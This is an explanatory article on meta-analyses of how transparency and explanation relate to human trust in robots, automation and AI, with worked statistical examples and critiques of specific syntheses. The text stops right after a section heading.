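# Transparency and Explanation as Predictors of Trust in Meta-Analyses of Automation and AI

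## What is being measured and how studies are pooled

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would do harm. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1980s, at first in cockpits, factories and banks, later with robots, and now with artificial intelligence (AI). A recurring question is whether people trust a system more when it shows how it works or gives reasons for its outputs. Results differ between experiments, so researchers use meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of trust in robots, and other teams have since done the same for automation and AI.

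### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Take a radiologist who reads chest X-rays with the help of an image classifier, a program that marks each image as suspicious or clear.

Her *trust* is her attitude that the classifier will help her find tumours, when it may be wrong and a missed tumour would harm a patient. This definition follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of human-factors research that later writers still use. The classifier's *trustworthiness* is how often it is right on this hospital's images, whatever anyone thinks of it. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics, and found that the papers often used the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters because people may trust a classifier more or less than its accuracy warrants.

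*Reliance* is behaviour. The radiologist relies on the classifier if she first reads an image as clear but changes her report after the classifier marks it as suspicious. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust because behaviour also depends on other factors, such as workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in her own skill. A radiologist may trust the classifier but skip it because it takes too long to load, and a tired colleague who trusts it little may still follow it at the end of a shift.

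*Acceptance* is willingness or intention to use a system, or its actual adoption, whether or not the use is warranted. The radiologist might vote to keep the classifier because it saves her typing, or use it because the hospital requires it. Duenser and Douglas point out that people at work often have little choice about technology they distrust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that in theories of technology acceptance, attitudes lead to intentions and intentions to behaviour. This is one reason so many researchers treat trust as a step towards adoption.

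*Calibration* is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which may lead to disuse. As an example of misuse, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and missed out on the benefits of automation. Other authors use the terms appropriate, warranted or justified trust for much the same idea.

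Trust can be well calibrated on average but still be too high or too low in particular cases. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of ordinary films and 70% of films from portable bedside machines, which make up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A radiologist who expects 90% accuracy on every film trusts it slightly too little on ordinary films and far too much on bedside ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust follows the system's capability from one function or moment to the next. They also describe resolution, which means that a large change in capability produces a comparably large change in trust. A single trust score given at the end of a session can't measure specificity or resolution.

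### Why transparency might raise trust, or lower it

*Transparency* is information that a system gives about its state, purpose, reasoning, limits or uncertainty. The classifier could give a confidence percentage, a note that it performs worse on bedside films, or its error rate over the past year. An *explanation* is a form of transparency that gives reasons for a particular output or describes how outputs are produced, such as a heat map over the part of the lung that most influenced the result. Usage of these terms also varies. Duenser and Douglas reserve "transparency" for access to how the system actually works and treat an explanation as a representation of it that the user must take on trust from the developer.

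Lee and See give the usual reason for expecting transparency to affect trust. They argue that people need trust when a system is too complex to understand completely. That trust rests on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Users can seldom observe any of this directly and get most of it through a display, so changing the display should change their trust. On process, Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and when those algorithms seem capable of doing the task.

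Of the two conditions in that sentence, transparency by itself helps only with understanding. A heat map that highlights a small shadow in the lung gives the radiologist reason to think better of the classifier, but if it highlights the hospital's label in the corner of the film, she learns that the output came from something irrelevant and should think worse of the classifier. Lee and See review many studies in which faults lowered trust, so a display that exposes faults can be expected to lower it too.

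In the experiments Lee and See cite, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Pilots who knew that a flight-path predictor was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the predictor and the raw data. Disclosing a weakness may therefore lower trust in general but still leave people willing to use the system where the weakness does not matter. Lee and See accordingly advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

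Displays can also raise trust without any change in the accuracy or quality of what they present. Pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, and readers found a research article more trustworthy when it included a formal photograph of its author.

Duenser and Douglas also cite the ethicist Reinhardt's argument that transparency reduces the need for trust, because someone who can check what a system does faces less uncertainty. Yet 108 of the 172 papers they reviewed discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, and many of these assumed that transparency and explainability would build trust. In theory, transparency could raise or lower trust, and the direction should depend on what the information reveals and whether the user can understand it.

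### Rated transparency, varied transparency and explanation method

Meta-analyses put at least three different predictors under the heading of transparency.

In some studies, the experimenter varies how transparent the system is. For example, the experimenter might show a classifier's confidence percentage to a randomly chosen half of the radiologists, then ask all of them to rate their trust in the classifier. The difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates the effect of showing the percentage.

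In other studies, users rate the system's transparency themselves. For example, every radiologist works with the same classifier and then marks, from 1 to 7, how far she agrees with a statement such as "I understand how this system reaches its results". The researcher correlates that rating with the trust rating. This measure is called *perceived transparency*. It can be high even when the system has disclosed nothing, since a radiologist whose own readings happened to agree with the classifier all morning may well feel that she understands it. It can also be low when a designer has added an explanation that nobody can follow. Most of the technical papers in Duenser and Douglas's sample did not examine whether users fully understood the explanations.

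A third group of studies compares explanation methods. One method is feature importance, which lists or highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Another shows similar past cases with their diagnoses. The result depends on whether a method is compared with no explanation or with another method. A study comparing feature importance with similar cases can find no difference even if both raise trust a good deal compared with no explanation.

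A synthesis that averages all of these produces a number that is hard to apply to any decision. A hospital can choose whether to display confidence percentages, but it cannot directly choose how transparent its staff find the system.

### Correlations and mean differences

The choice of predictor usually settles the statistic. Two ratings from the same people give a correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

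where xᵢ is person i's transparency rating, yᵢ is that person's trust rating, and a bar marks an average. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear association. Its square, r², is the share of the variance in one rating that goes along with the other.

Two experimental groups give a standardised mean difference:

d = (ȳ₂ − ȳ₁) / s, with s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

The numerator is the difference between the groups' average trust ratings, and s is their pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of ratings within a group. Dividing by s means that results from a 7-point scale can be compared with results from a 100-point scale. If 20 radiologists with the confidence display give an average rating of 5.1, another 20 without it average 4.6, and s is 1.0, then d = (5.1 − 4.6) / 1.0 = 0.50.

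Small samples make d slightly too large. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by about 1 − 3/(4m − 1), where m = n₁ + n₂ − 2. With 40 radiologists, m is 38, the factor is 0.98, and g is 0.49. For most purposes, readers can treat d and g as the same.

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels come from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who warned against applying them rigidly. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, cites aspirin research in which a correlation of about 0.03 amounted to thousands of prevented deaths.

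### Converting one into the other

To compare a pooled correlation with a pooled difference, people commonly use

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.20 converts to d = 0.40 / √0.96, or about 0.41, while r² is 0.04. The same result can therefore be reported as 4% of the variance or as a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and an author can make it sound negligible or respectable by choosing the scale.

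The 2 in the formula hides an assumption, which a short derivation brings out. Suppose trust rises in a straight line with x. Between two people who differ by w standard deviations on x, the expected gap in trust is r × w standard deviations of trust. The spread of trust among people with the *same* x is smaller than the overall spread by the factor √(1 − r²). Dividing the gap by that spread, as d does, gives

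d = r × w / √(1 − r²)

and the usual formula is the case w = 2. When x is membership in one of two groups of equal size, coded 0 and 1, its standard deviation is one half, so moving from one group to the other really is a move of two standard deviations. That is the case for which the conversion was worked out, as Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *A Simple, Interpretable Conversion from Pearson's Correlation to Cohen's d*, point out. When x is a rating, the formula compares a person with someone two standard deviations higher, roughly a sceptic with an enthusiast. Mathur and VanderWeele's own method has the analyst choose the contrast openly.

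| r | Share of variance (r²) | d, two standard deviations apart | d, one standard deviation apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1.15 | 0.58 |

The shortcut formula is inaccurate when the groups differ in size. In Metsämuuronen's example, a correlation of 0.25 between group membership and an outcome corresponds to d = 0.52 if the groups are the same size, but to d = 1.18 if one group contains 95% of the people. The formula also requires the relation to be roughly linear and the spread of trust to be about the same at every level of x. Meeting these conditions does not make the correlation causal.

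Pustejovsky (2013), in *Converting from d to r to z*, discusses a case from exercise psychology that closely parallels the transparency literature. One study asked 165 high-school students how much they felt others supported their autonomy and how much they intended to exercise, and the two ratings correlated at 0.58. Another study trained an instructor to teach in an autonomy-supporting way and compared the class with a conventional one. Intentions to exercise averaged 5.67 in the autonomy-supporting class and 4.67 in the conventional one (d = 0.70). A meta-analysis pooled both studies as evidence on the same relationship. The usual formula converts the students' correlation to d = 1.42, about twice the experimental figure.

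Part of that gap may be an artefact of the conversion, which assumes that the new teaching style moved perceived support by two standard deviations. Pustejovsky reports shifts of 2.18 standard deviations after five weeks and 1.22 after ten. If we reverse the derivation, the experiment's d of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 when w is 2.18 and 0.50 when w is 1.22. He concludes that combining correlational and experimental evidence may be useful in only a few circumstances, perhaps only for measuring how far the two disagree. Hancock and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2011 synthesis by pooling correlations and experimental differences separately.

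### Why the pooled correlation supports a weaker claim

When a researcher randomly assigns radiologists to see the confidence percentage or not, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference in trust beyond what chance would produce comes from the assignment. Pustejovsky therefore describes an experimental d as the average causal effect of putting people in one condition rather than the other.

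A correlation between ratings of transparency and trust has several possible sources. Perceived transparency may raise trust, or a radiologist may judge a classifier more understandable because she already trusts it. The classifier's accuracy may also raise both ratings, by making people trust it and making its outputs look reasonable to them. Because the same person gives both ratings on the same form, her general mood or habit of choosing high numbers can also strengthen the correlation (common-method variance).

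Pooling fifty studies with the same weakness makes the estimate more precise, but what is being estimated stays just as ambiguous. The biases would cancel only if they were about equally strong in both directions, but all the sources just named would tend to inflate the correlation.

A result on the d scale does not always come from an experiment. A researcher can split radiologists at the median of their transparency ratings, compare the trust of the upper and lower halves, and report a d. That d still describes an association between two ratings. The result is experimental only if the experimenter, rather than the respondent, determined the level of transparency.

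Even with random assignment, an experiment on displaying a classifier's confidence percentage establishes the effect of that display only for the users and classifier tested. If the outcome was measured by questionnaire, a change in radiologists' answers, for example, does not show that they changed their reports.

### Pooling and heterogeneity

Most meta-analysis is a weighted average, according to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical review organisation Cochrane gives its authors:

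pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where yᵢ is now the effect found in study i and wᵢ its weight. Many analysts first convert each correlation to Fisher's z, ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], whose sampling variance is close to 1/(n − 3) whatever the size of the correlation. They average the z values and convert the result back to r.

A *fixed-effect* analysis weights each study by wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ², where SEᵢ is the study's standard error, the uncertainty due to its limited sample. The usual interpretation assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. This is hard to believe for trust research, where one study might test a heat map for radiologists and another a status light on a warehouse robot.

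A *random-effects* analysis allows the true effects to differ between studies and estimates the centre of their distribution. The weights become wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²), where τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects, so they are more equal than in a fixed-effects analysis. If one study has a standard error of 0.05 and another 0.20, the first gets 16 times the weight of the second with fixed effects, but about 1.4 times with random effects and τ² = 0.09. Deeks and colleagues point out that if small studies tend to report larger effects, perhaps because small studies with unremarkable results stay unpublished, the random-effects average moves towards those larger effects.

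Analysts do not always use a random-effects model when they should. Riley and colleagues (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used one. In 26 of them, the differences between studies were potentially moderate or large, beyond what chance would produce. Ignoring such differences makes the confidence interval too narrow.

Differences between results beyond what chance would produce go by the name of *heterogeneity*. The most quoted measure is

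I² = τ² / (τ² + s²) × 100%

where s² is here the typical sampling variance of a study. It is a share, and so it depends on how large the studies are. Imagine 25 experiments on transparency with about 180 participants each, an average effect of g = 0.40 and τ = 0.30. A typical standard error is then 0.15, and I² comes to 80%, which Deeks and colleagues' rough guide would class as considerable. Give the experiments 40 participants each and I² drops to about 47%, although the true effects vary exactly as much as before.

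The *prediction interval* answers the more practical question of where the true effect in a new, comparable study is likely to lie:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

Here M is the pooled mean, SE(M) is its standard error, and t is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. In the imaginary case with 180 participants per experiment, SE(M) is about 0.067 and t is 2.06. The confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.26 to 0.54, and the prediction interval runs from −0.23 to 1.03. It is fairly certain that transparency raises trust on average in these experiments, but it would lower trust in about one setting in eleven. If Lee and See are right that transparency helps when it reveals competence and hurts when it reveals faults, one should expect a wide prediction interval like this.

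A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the mean effect, and with enough studies it becomes very narrow however much the true effects differ. Many meta-analyses report only this interval, and readers mistake it for the range of effects. Prediction intervals have weaknesses too. They assume that true effects follow a normal distribution, and with fewer than about five studies they can be far too wide or too narrow.

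The next step is to look for what makes the effects differ, either by comparing subgroups of studies or by meta-regression, which relates effect size to features of the studies. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and they stress that subgroup comparisons are observational even when every study is a randomised experiment. Suppose the experiments that show users feature importance average g = 0.5 and those that show similar past cases average 0.2. No one randomly assigned the experiments to explanation methods, so the feature-importance studies may also have used better classifiers, less experienced users or a different trust questionnaire, and any of these could account for the gap.

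## Syntheses of many causes of trust in robots, automation and AI

The broadest meta-analyses of trust include studies of anything that might affect it, from a robot's error rate to the user's age. Researchers call these influences antecedents, sort them into categories and average the results within each category. Transparency is one of dozens of antecedents, and it gets its own estimate only if the researchers found enough studies of it and sorted them into a narrow enough category.

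### Trust in robots

Hancock and colleagues published their 2011 synthesis on robots as a journal article and as a longer report for the US Army. The report, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), lists every effect size behind the averages, so readers can check what each average contains.

They searched library databases, Army technical reports and the web for work on robots and trust, and asked specialists in the armed forces, industry and universities to suggest more. They then repeated the search with 21 further terms, which included "false alarm", "workload", "predictability" and "culture" but not "transparency", "explanation" or "feedback".

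To qualify, a study had to measure trust as an outcome, concern a robot rather than some other machine, involve people who watched or worked with one (in person or in simulation), and report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Of the 168 articles collected, 78 concerned trust in something other than a robot, 42 contained no data, 23 did not measure trust as an outcome and six lacked the necessary statistics, which left 19. One of those six was a master's thesis, *Increasing operator trust through knowledge*, which, judging by its title, was closer to the topic of transparency than any of the 19 included papers.

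Hancock and colleagues sorted the antecedents of trust into three groups. Robot-related factors covered performance (such as reliability, false alarms and level of automation) and attributes (such as appearance, personality and physical closeness). Human-related factors covered people's abilities and characteristics, and environmental factors covered the team and the task. The results below include 95% confidence intervals where Hancock and colleagues reported them.

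| Factors | Pooled r | Papers | Pooled d | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 10 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) | 11 |
| Robot | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) | 8 |
| Robot performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
| Human | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

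They concluded that a robot's performance has the largest influence on trust.

The Army report labels each of the 69 correlations and 47 group differences with its antecedent. None is labeled transparency, explanation or feedback, so there is no row for transparency. The closest label is communication, which has four group differences between 0.04 and 0.20. Three of them come from a study of implicit and explicit communication styles, which differ from how much a robot discloses about itself.

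Hancock and colleagues do seem to have considered transparency a possible cause of trust. *Framing Factors* (Cameron, Aitken and colleagues, 2015), which reviews how researchers had studied some of the 33 factors in the 2011 model, lists transparency among the factors based on robot performance. If Hancock and colleagues had found a transparency experiment, they would therefore have averaged its results with those of experiments on reliability and false alarms.

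Cameron and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why that would have been unhelpful. Desai and co-workers had people control a robot and rate their trust in it every 25 seconds. The robot's failures lowered trust, but warnings that its reliability might be about to drop did not. The 2011 scheme counts both as "performance", so averaging their effects would hide this difference.

Cameron and colleagues make a more general complaint that the scheme's factors overlap. The scheme lists "behaviour" as one factor and dependability, failure rates and false alarms as separate ones, although these are all aspects of a robot's behaviour. It classes operator workload as a human factor, but classes task complexity and multitasking, which psychologists use to create workload, as environmental. Two careful coders could therefore include the same experiment in different averages.

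### What "robot performance" contains

Reliability is the natural factor to compare with transparency. A hospital deciding how to spend its money might want to know whether radiologists' trust depends more on a classifier's accuracy or on the quality of its explanations. The effects listed in the Army report don't support using the figure for robot performance to represent accuracy in that comparison.

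The experimental figure, d = 0.71, comes from two papers. A doctoral dissertation by Ross supplied nine comparisons between higher and lower reliability, which range from −0.08 to 1.12 and average 0.71. Tsui, Desai and Yanco supplied six comparisons between slower and faster robot behaviour, which range from −0.26 to 1.54 and average 0.74. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that two studies may not give a stable estimate, although they point out that both effects were sizeable. But one study concerns errors and the other speed, so neither can confirm the other, and only Ross's dissertation provides experimental evidence on reliability.

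The correlational figure, r = 0.34, pools 19 correlations from five papers. Eleven are labelled "reliability", and they range from −0.44 to 0.57, with a simple average of 0.00. The other eight, for predictability, dependability, level of automation and robot behaviour, average 0.50. The pooled figure is therefore not the correlation between a robot's reliability and people's trust in it. The simple averages don't show that reliability is unimportant, because they ignore sample size and nine of the eleven reliability correlations come from Ross's dissertation, whose group comparisons suggest a substantial effect.

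The 0.34 may not be about robots, either. The highest correlation, 0.86, comes from an article on pilots' opinions of cockpit automation. Five more, between 0.48 and 0.69, come from an article on task load, trust in automation and the detection of deception. Judging by their titles, both articles concern the kind of automation that Hancock and colleagues meant to exclude.

Ross's dissertation also weighs heavily in the rest of the synthesis, accounting for 26 of the 69 correlations and 12 of the 47 group differences. Fifteen of its correlations concern a robot's type or human likeness. Nearly all of these are close to zero, which helps explain why "robot attributes" has a correlation of only 0.03. The experimental figure for robot attributes largely covers different attributes. It is much higher, at 0.47, partly because it includes several large effects of having the robot physically in the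 room.

### Why the overall averages mean little

The overall figures of 0.26 and 0.71 are even harder to interpret. For reliability, everyone subtracts trust in the less reliable robot from trust in the more reliable one, but there is no natural order for subtracting one culture's trust from another's. In two of the comparisons that Hancock and colleagues pooled, American participants trusted a robot more than Chinese participants did. In a third, Chinese participants trusted one more than Germans did. Hancock and colleagues entered all three into the average as positive numbers (0.29, 0.19 and 1.70). If they had subtracted in the opposite order, the same results would have lowered the average.

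"Experimental" is also a loose label here, since some of the 47 effects, including the culture comparisons, are differences between existing groups, such as nationalities or age groups.

Another weakness is that the confidence intervals reflect little besides sampling error. For the overall correlation, the interval is 0.05 either side, about what a single study of 1,228 participants would give. But by Hancock and colleagues' own calculation, sampling error accounted for only 5% of the variation between results for the overall correlation, and 3% for robot performance. If we take their variance figures at face value and allow the true effects to differ, ten papers give an interval for the overall correlation from about 0 to 0.5.

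At least one cell in the table looks wrong. The pooled effect of human factors, −0.02, is supposed to combine effects of +0.01 and −0.88 from two studies with 202 participants in total, which would require giving the first study about 97% of the weight. The interval for the correlation of environmental factors is also inconsistent, since it includes zero according to the text but starts at 0.02 in the table.

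None of this is surprising in a first attempt with 19 papers, and Hancock and colleagues say repeatedly that the evidence was thin and that nearly all of it consisted of ratings people gave once, after the interaction. Later readers go wrong when they treat a single figure, such as 0.71 for performance, as a settled property of robots.

### Automation in general

Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, extended the subject from robots to all automation, which gave them more data. They calculated 164 pairwise effects (differences between two conditions or groups) from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Across all factors, the average pairwise effect was g = 0.48 and the average correlation was r = 0.34. The averages were g = 0.49 and r = 0.16 for human-related factors, and g = 0.53 and r = 0.41 for automation-related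 factors. Too few studies examined environmental factors to calculate a separate average.

None of these headline figures isolates transparency. A reader might still reason that transparency is a feature of the automation, that automation-related factors have an effect of 0.53, and that transparency therefore has an effect of about 0.53. A small invented example shows what is wrong with this. Take 20 experiments of equal weight, 18 of which vary reliability and two of which vary transparency. If the reliability experiments average 0.60 and the transparency experiments average −0.10, the category average is

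(18 × 0.60 + 2 × (−0.10)) / 20 = 0.53

If instead the reliability experiments average 0.45 and the transparency experiments 1.25, it is

(18 × 0.45 + 2 × 1.25) / 20 = 0.53

When one factor supplies most of the studies in a category, we can infer almost nothing about the other factors from the category's average. The same average could occur whether transparency slightly lowers trust or raises it enormously.

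The two statistics also differ in a way that raises doubt about what the categories contain. By the usual conversion, the automation-related correlation of 0.41 corresponds to a d of about 0.90, well above the 0.53 from pairwise comparisons, but the human-related correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a d of about 0.32, below the 0.49 from pairwise comparisons. If correlations generally exaggerated effects, they would be higher in both categories, so the correlational and pairwise studies probably examined different factors under the same headings, or the same factors over different ranges.

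### An estimate for transparency in AI

Work on AI kept much the same scheme at first. A 2023 meta-analysis of trust in AI by Kaplan and colleagues drew on 65 articles. According to Yu's *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025), Kaplan's team grouped predictors of trust by whether they related to the AI, the human or the context, and distinguished four common uses of AI: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles, and algorithms with no body or persona.

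Yu's own meta-analysis, conducted with Trevor Yu and Shota Kawasaki for a doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, divides the antecedents into finer categories and estimates transparency separately. The team searched seven databases for articles on trust in AI that had appeared by April 2023 and found 1,107 after removing duplicates. Of these, 236 dealt with individuals' trust in AI. The meta-analysis used 104, which contained 120 independent studies and 592 effect sizes. The team excluded another 67 because they did not report a sample size or a result that could be converted into a correlation. That is about two in five of the otherwise suitable articles, a large loss if their results differed from the rest.

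Two coders independently coded 30% of the articles, agreed well (an average kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) and split the rest. They defined transparency as how apparent an AI's operating rules and inner logic are to the user. This definition is close to what Lee and See call process information, and it excludes disclosures such as error rates.

The pooled figures are not plain averages of correlations. Yu used a method from the psychologists Hunter and Schmidt that corrects for the inconsistency of questionnaires. People answer any questionnaire with some random error, which weakens its correlation with everything else. The correction is

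ρ = r / √(a₁ × a₂)

where r is the observed correlation and a₁ and a₂ measure how consistently the items on each questionnaire agree with each other (Cronbach's alpha, at most 1). Suppose that radiologists rate a classifier's transparency and their trust in it on two scales, both with an alpha of 0.88. An observed correlation of 0.23 then becomes 0.23 / 0.88, or 0.26. If the experimenter varied the transparency instead, Yu set that alpha to 1, and the same 0.23 becomes only 0.25. The correction is reasonable for random error, but it also enlarges any bias that the two ratings share.

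These are the results that bear most closely on transparency:

| Antecedent | What it covers | ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Quality of the information the AI produces | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Anthropomorphism | Seeing the AI as having human qualities | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Interaction quality | Quality of the exchange with the AI | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
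| Transparency | How apparent the AI's rules and logic are | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Performance | Competence at the task, including accuracy and reliability | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

Taken at face value, transparency is associated with about 7% of the variance in trust. Removing one unusual study lowers the estimate only to 0.25.

The confidence interval is narrow, but the true correlations vary a good deal around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Yu reports an 80% credibility interval, which is similar to a prediction interval, from 0.01 to 0.51. Yu takes an interval that excludes zero as a sign that the effect holds across all samples, but an 80% interval leaves out a fifth of the distribution. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about one setting in ten would have a correlation of zero or below. For performance, whose 80% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.56,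 the share would be about one in six.

The figure of 0.26 also combines surveys of perceived transparency with experiments that varied transparency. Yu's results for performance show that these two kinds of study can give very different estimates. Performance and trust correlated at 0.36 in correlational studies and 0.15 in experiments (roughly 0.77 and 0.30 on the d scale), and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The combined estimate of 0.24 is too low for the surveys and too high for the experiments.

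Transparency overlaps with neighbouring categories, which adds to the uncertainty. Yu separates transparency from the quality of the information an AI provides, which includes its richness, precision and fit to the individual. A detailed explanation tailored to a radiologist's question could plausibly go under either heading. The human-related factor "ability to understand" also overlaps with transparency. It had a correlation of 0.51 with trust, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include zero. A questionnaire item such as "I understand how this system reaches its results" might measure the system's transparency or the person's ability.

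Later in the thesis, Yu divides transparency into four facets: whether the AI discloses how or why it reached a decision, whether the information it delivers is accurate, whether a person with little technical knowledge can understand it, and whether it is personalised. The meta-analysis counted accurate results as performance and personalised information as information quality, so the meaning of "transparency" changes within the thesis. Even a separate estimate for transparency is still an average over a category, though a smaller and more sensible one than "automation-related factors".

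### Transparency compared with reliability

In Yu's figures, transparency (0.26) and performance (0.24) predict trust about equally well. But Yu's performance category covers more than reliability. It also includes ease of use, satisfaction with the system and the expectation that it will help people do their jobs. For example, a radiologist's view that a classifier is easy to use and a measured error rate of 5% both count as performance. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that showing how a system works matters as much for trust as making it reliable.

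The comparison also depends on how researchers measure performance. Its correlation with trust was 0.15 in experiments that varied performance and 0.36 in correlational studies. In a separate part of Yu's synthesis, people's belief that the AI is capable, one of three dimensions of perceived trustworthiness, correlated with trust at 0.70. Predictors correlate more strongly with answers to a trust questionnaire when they are closer to its wording. A fair comparison of transparency and reliability would have to use the same kind of evidence for both, ideally experiments that vary the two independently with the same users.

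Performance also correlated more strongly with trust measured as an attitude (0.28) than with trust measured as behaviour (0.14). The confidence intervals barely touched, but the difference across all the ways of measuring trust was not statistically significant. Comparing rated trust in transparency studies with reliance in reliability studies could therefore produce a difference that is due to how trust was measured rather than to transparency or reliability.

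The older syntheses offer no better comparison of reliability and transparency. Hancock and colleagues had experimental results on reliability from one dissertation and none on transparency. Schaefer and colleagues had many more studies, but their main averages combine whatever features of automation those studies examined. Hancock and colleagues' 0.71 for robot performance (errors and speed) and Yu's 0.26 for transparency do not show that reliability matters nearly three times as much, because the two figures are on different scales. Converted to the d scale, 0.26 becomes about 0.54, but the figures still come from mostly different machines, users and research designs.

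Comparing averages also hides how the two factors depend on each other. Lee and See's reasoning implies that the effect of transparency should vary with the system's accuracy. The wide spread of correlations in Yu's synthesis is consistent with this but cannot confirm it. Yu tested whether effects differed by the measure of trust, the study design, the setting and the form the AI took (a robot, a virtual agent or software embedded in something else), but not by the AI's accuracy. A study in which an explanation made people rightly suspicious of a bad classifier would lower the pooled correlation, as if transparency had failed.

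Yu also pooled the much smaller literature on the consequences of trust, where most outcomes had only one or two effect sizes. Greater trust in the AI was associated with worse performance, with a correlation of −0.38 (confidence interval −0.50 to −0.26). The correlation does not establish whether people did badly because they trusted the AI too much, but it is a reason not to treat every rise in trust as an improvement.

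All of these estimates also predate most research on generative AI. Yu finished collecting studies in April 2023 and left it out because little academic work on it existed then. The estimate of 0.26 comes mainly from studies of recommenders, diagnostic aids, voice assistants, robots and automated vehicles. A chatbot that writes a fluent justification for every answer, right or wrong, gives people a different kind of explanation from a confidence percentage or a heat map, so there is no particular reason to expect the same correlation.

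## Pooled correlations between explainability and trust

Yu's figure of 0.26 for transparency comes from a synthesis of everything that might affect trust in AI. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, looked only at explainability, a system's capacity to explain how it produces its outputs, to examine the common assumption that explainability in itself raises users' trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, call this the explainability-trust hypothesis, a term from Kästner and co-workers. They report that many researchers in explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods such as heat maps, assume the hypothesis openly or tacitly, although tests of it have given mixed results.

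Atf and Lewis limited their search to computer science and to the years 2017 to 2024. They found 1,305 records and kept 90 studies. Psychologists, doctors and communication researchers also study explanations, often in journals that such a search would miss. The start date excludes older research on automation in cockpits and factories.

### The average correlation and its spread

The random-effects average was r = 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The fixed-effect average was almost the same, at 0.204. I² was 78% and τ² was 0.009.

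A correlation of 0.196 corresponds to about 4% of the variance in trust. For example, if two randomly chosen radiologists rate the same classifier, the one who finds it more explainable will also trust it more about 56% of the time, assuming both ratings are normally distributed. With no correlation, this would happen 50% of the time.

The confidence interval covers only the average, but the published figures are enough to calculate a prediction interval as well. If τ² is on the Fisher z scale, as is usual when analysts pool correlations, the steps are:

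- The average of 0.196 becomes ½ ln(1.196/0.804) = 0.199.
- The confidence limits become 0.176 and 0.222, so SE(M) is (0.222 − 0.176)/3.92, or about 0.012.
- With 90 studies, t is 1.99, and the interval is 0.199 ± 1.99 × √(0.009 + 0.012²), or 0.009 to 0.389.
- Converted back to correlations, that is about 0.01 to 0.37.

If τ² is on the scale of the correlations themselves, the interval is 0.01 to 0.39, so the assumption makes little difference.

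In a new system, the correlation between explainability and trust could therefore be almost zero or nearly twice the average. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about one setting in 50 would have a negative correlation, about one in seven would have a correlation below 0.10, and about one in eight would have a correlation above 0.30.

To estimate roughly how much trust a designer might gain, suppose that adding a heat map raises radiologists' ratings of a classifier's explainability by half a standard deviation and, generously, that the whole correlation is causal. Trust then rises by 0.5 × 0.196, or about 0.10 standard deviations, which is 0.12 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. The gain would be 0.22 points at the top of the prediction interval and practically nothing at the bottom. Someone who mistook the confidence interval for the range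 of effects would expect a gain of between 0.10 and 0.13 points in every setting.

### The kind of study behind the average

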